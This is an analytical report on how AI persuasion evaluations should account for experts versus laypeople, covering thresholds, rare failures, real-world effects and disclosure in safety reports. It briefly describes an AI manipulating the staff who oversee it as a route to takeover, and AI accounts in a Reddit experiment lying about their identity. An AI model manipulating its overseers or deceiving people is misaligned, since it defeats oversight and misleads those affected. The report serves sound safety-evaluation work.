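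The evidence on countries has a similar weakness. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, for example, they were more likely to commit money but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. But these comparisons combined people who talked with a model and people who read cards, so they show that Indian participants responded differently to the experiments as a whole, not necessarily to AI.

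Because answers varied this much between groups of crowd workers, it isn't safe to assume that professionals such as pharmacists would respond like crowd workers. But the study doesn't indicate whether they would be easier or harder to persuade. The funds and supplements were fictitious, so even a professional investor or pharmacist would have had no prior knowledge of them.

The study did vary expertise in its simulated conversations. The researchers told language models to act as people with high or low knowledge and high or low resistance, then counted the manipulative tactics in these conversations. They also asked the real finance participants three questions about interest, inflation and risk. Comparing the AI's effect on high and low scorers would be an easy first check on whether knowledge matters, although three questions can't identify a professional investor.

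### Which threats need data on experts?

The public is the right group to test for mass political persuasion, because campaigns care about how many voters they can reach and how far they can move the average one. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. Testing domain experts, such as cardiologists, would add almost nothing to that calculation.

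The same is true of most fraud, since the victims are ordinary customers or people looking for love online. The test group still has to resemble the victims, who may be older or lonelier than people on survey panels. Fraud against a company's accounts department is different, because checking payments is the staff's job.

Other threats depend on people judging claims in their own field. A drug company, or someone posing as one, might use a model to get doctors to prescribe a medicine that doesn't work. A model might persuade a technical reviewer that a design flaw is harmless. Tests on the public are poor evidence about these cases because the claims and people's ability to check them are different.

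Officials fall somewhere between laypeople and experts. A health minister trained as a lawyer is a layperson on vaccines, and data on educated members of the public might predict the minister's response reasonably well. The scientists who advise the minister are experts, and a persuader could target them or the minister. Vivalt and Coville found that officials were more certain than researchers about aid programmes they knew less well, so a high position is a poor sign of expertise.

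*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) argues that the ability to manipulate people better than any human can is central to many of the most likely early ways AI could take control from humans. A model might need to convince the staff who oversee it and judge whether it is safe. They know more than the public about how models fail and may expect manipulation, but they also work with models every day and may have come to trust them. Tests on survey participants can't show whether this wariness or this trust matters more.

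### Why a lay result is not a bound for experts

Specialists can shift their beliefs less or more than laypeople do, so a developer can't assume that a test on the public gives a worst case. A model that fails to persuade laypeople might still persuade specialists. Two invented examples show how the results can differ in each direction. In both, the developer treats a model as dangerous if it shifts belief by an average of 10 points or more.

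In the first example, a model argues that a common blood thinner doesn't prevent strokes. Laypeople move 14 points because the argument sounds scientific. Because cardiologists know the trials that contradict it, they move only 4. The lay result exceeds the threshold, but the model poses little danger to cardiologists on this claim.

In the second example, the model falsely claims that the drug builds up in patients with a particular gene variant. Laypeople don't see why this matters and move 6 points. Cardiologists realise that it would change the dose for many patients, can't find the supposed study in time, and move 13 points. The model passes the test on laypeople but would have failed the same test on cardiologists.

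A fixed adjustment wouldn't solve the problem, because experts moved about 0.3 times as far as laypeople in the first example and 2.2 times as far in the second. Lowering the lay threshold to 5 points would catch the second model but also flag many others. In probably the largest study so far, according to Simon, AI moved the public by around 10 points on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI systems reliably out-persuade expert humans. Even a 10-point threshold may therefore no longer separate dangerous models from ordinary ones.

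### Are expert tests worth the cost?

Tests on experts are slow and developers release models often, so a model may be out of date by the time a study has recruited enough doctors. OpenAI's framework gives frequent releases as a reason to favour automated tests that developers can run quickly.

Alongside automated tests, the same framework provides for "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies of biological risks and assessments by outside experts. As a compromise, developers could treat studies of professionals as deep dives. They could test every major model on the public and run an expert study when a model is much more persuasive than the last one they tested on experts, or when they plan to sell it to hospitals or governments.

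An expert study also doesn't need the full comparison with laypeople. Testing whether expertise generally protects against persuasion takes well over a thousand clinicians, but testing whether one model shifts clinicians' views by about 6 points takes roughly 70 per group if each judges four claims. Several developers could share the cost of a permanent panel, though its members would gradually become familiar with persuasion tests.

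### One persuaded specialist

Averages can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a model has no effect on 49 out of 50 safety reviewers but moves the other one by 50 points, enough for that reviewer to approve a dangerous design. The average shift is only 1 point, far below any likely threshold.

If a persuader can try many people and needs only one to agree, the chance of success is:

chance of persuading at least one = 1 − (1 − chance of persuading each)^(number of people)

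If a persuader approaches 50 reviewers and has a 2 per cent chance of persuading each one, the chance of persuading at least one is 64 per cent, assuming their responses are independent. The true chance is lower, because an argument that fails with one reviewer will often fail with their colleagues for the same reason.

A small study can't rule out such rare failures. Even if a model persuades none of 100 experts, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, it would have a 78 per cent chance of persuading at least one of 50 people. Developers should therefore not rely on expert tests alone to show that a model is safe.

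Organisations can reduce this weakness without knowing exactly how persuasive a model is. If two reviewers must approve a design independently and each has a 2 per cent chance of being fooled, the chance that both are fooled falls to 0.04 per cent. The protection is much weaker if both reviewers consult the same chatbot.

### Does persuasion in the laboratory carry over to the world?

These tests may not matter much if AI persuades people only in experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections, with little sign that the advertisements worked. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this, but Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted. None of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject rose above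 the second level of a six-level impact scale.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and most political advertisements are very different from conversations. OpenAI can also only report the influence operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones.

When a campaign used a chatbot to text voters, only 1.7 per cent replied. Even if everyone who replied had shifted their views by 10 points, the average shift across all the voters contacted would have been 0.17 points. Tadepalli and Simon both conclude that the hard part is getting people's attention, which experimenters secure by paying participants.

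Getting people's attention should be much less of a problem with professionals who already use AI for work, because a doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient has chosen to read its answer. In the Qazi trial, about 70 per cent of physicians consulted ChatGPT when they had the option. Fewer might do so outside a study, but the trial's figure is about 40 times the share of voters who replied to the campaign's chatbot. The gap between laboratory and real-world persuasion may therefore be smaller for professionals than for voters, at least when the persuasion comes through a tool they already trust.

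Laboratory tests can also understate what AI can do. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's arguments at the 78th percentile. Linch compares this with a covert experiment that researchers in Zurich ran on r/ChangeMyView itself, in which GPT-4o's accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98 per cent of users. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them is only suggestive. But the Reddit accounts lied about who they were, as a malicious persuader would, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Ethics committees rarely allow researchers to test this kind of deception.

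Linch still puts AI's overall persuasive ability between a typical person's and a typical professional persuader's, mainly because its visible effects have been small. That view is reasonable for persuasion in general but less reassuring about doctors or safety reviewers, because a few changed decisions in a hospital or laboratory would be much harder to notice than a swing in an election.

### What a safety report should disclose

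Readers of a safety report can't tell which threats a persuasion result applies to unless the developer says who took part. The report should give the participants' occupations and countries, and explain how the researchers recruited them and checked their credentials. Calling them "experts" is not enough, because readers may take that to mean experts in persuasion.

Evaluators should also report whether the disputed claims were in the participants' own field, whether they were true, false or contested, whether they concerned real or invented things, and what the control group did.

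Evaluations should report a margin of error for each group they describe. Combining 5,000 members of the public with 50 doctors gives a precise average that reveals almost nothing about the doctors. Evaluations should also report how many people changed sides next to the average, so readers can see whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat models, capability levels and outside testing separately in its section on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A section on manipulation could follow the same plan and match each threat to the people tested. For example, it might report that in a trial of 140 licensed family doctors, half of them in a control group, a model moved opinions 5 points towards false claims about blood-pressure treatment, with a margin of error from 1 to 9 points, and that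 three doctors changed sides. If the threshold were 10 points, this would be fairly good evidence that the model's average effect on family doctors judging such claims is below it. The report should also state that the developer has not tested the model on the specialists who write the treatment guidelines.
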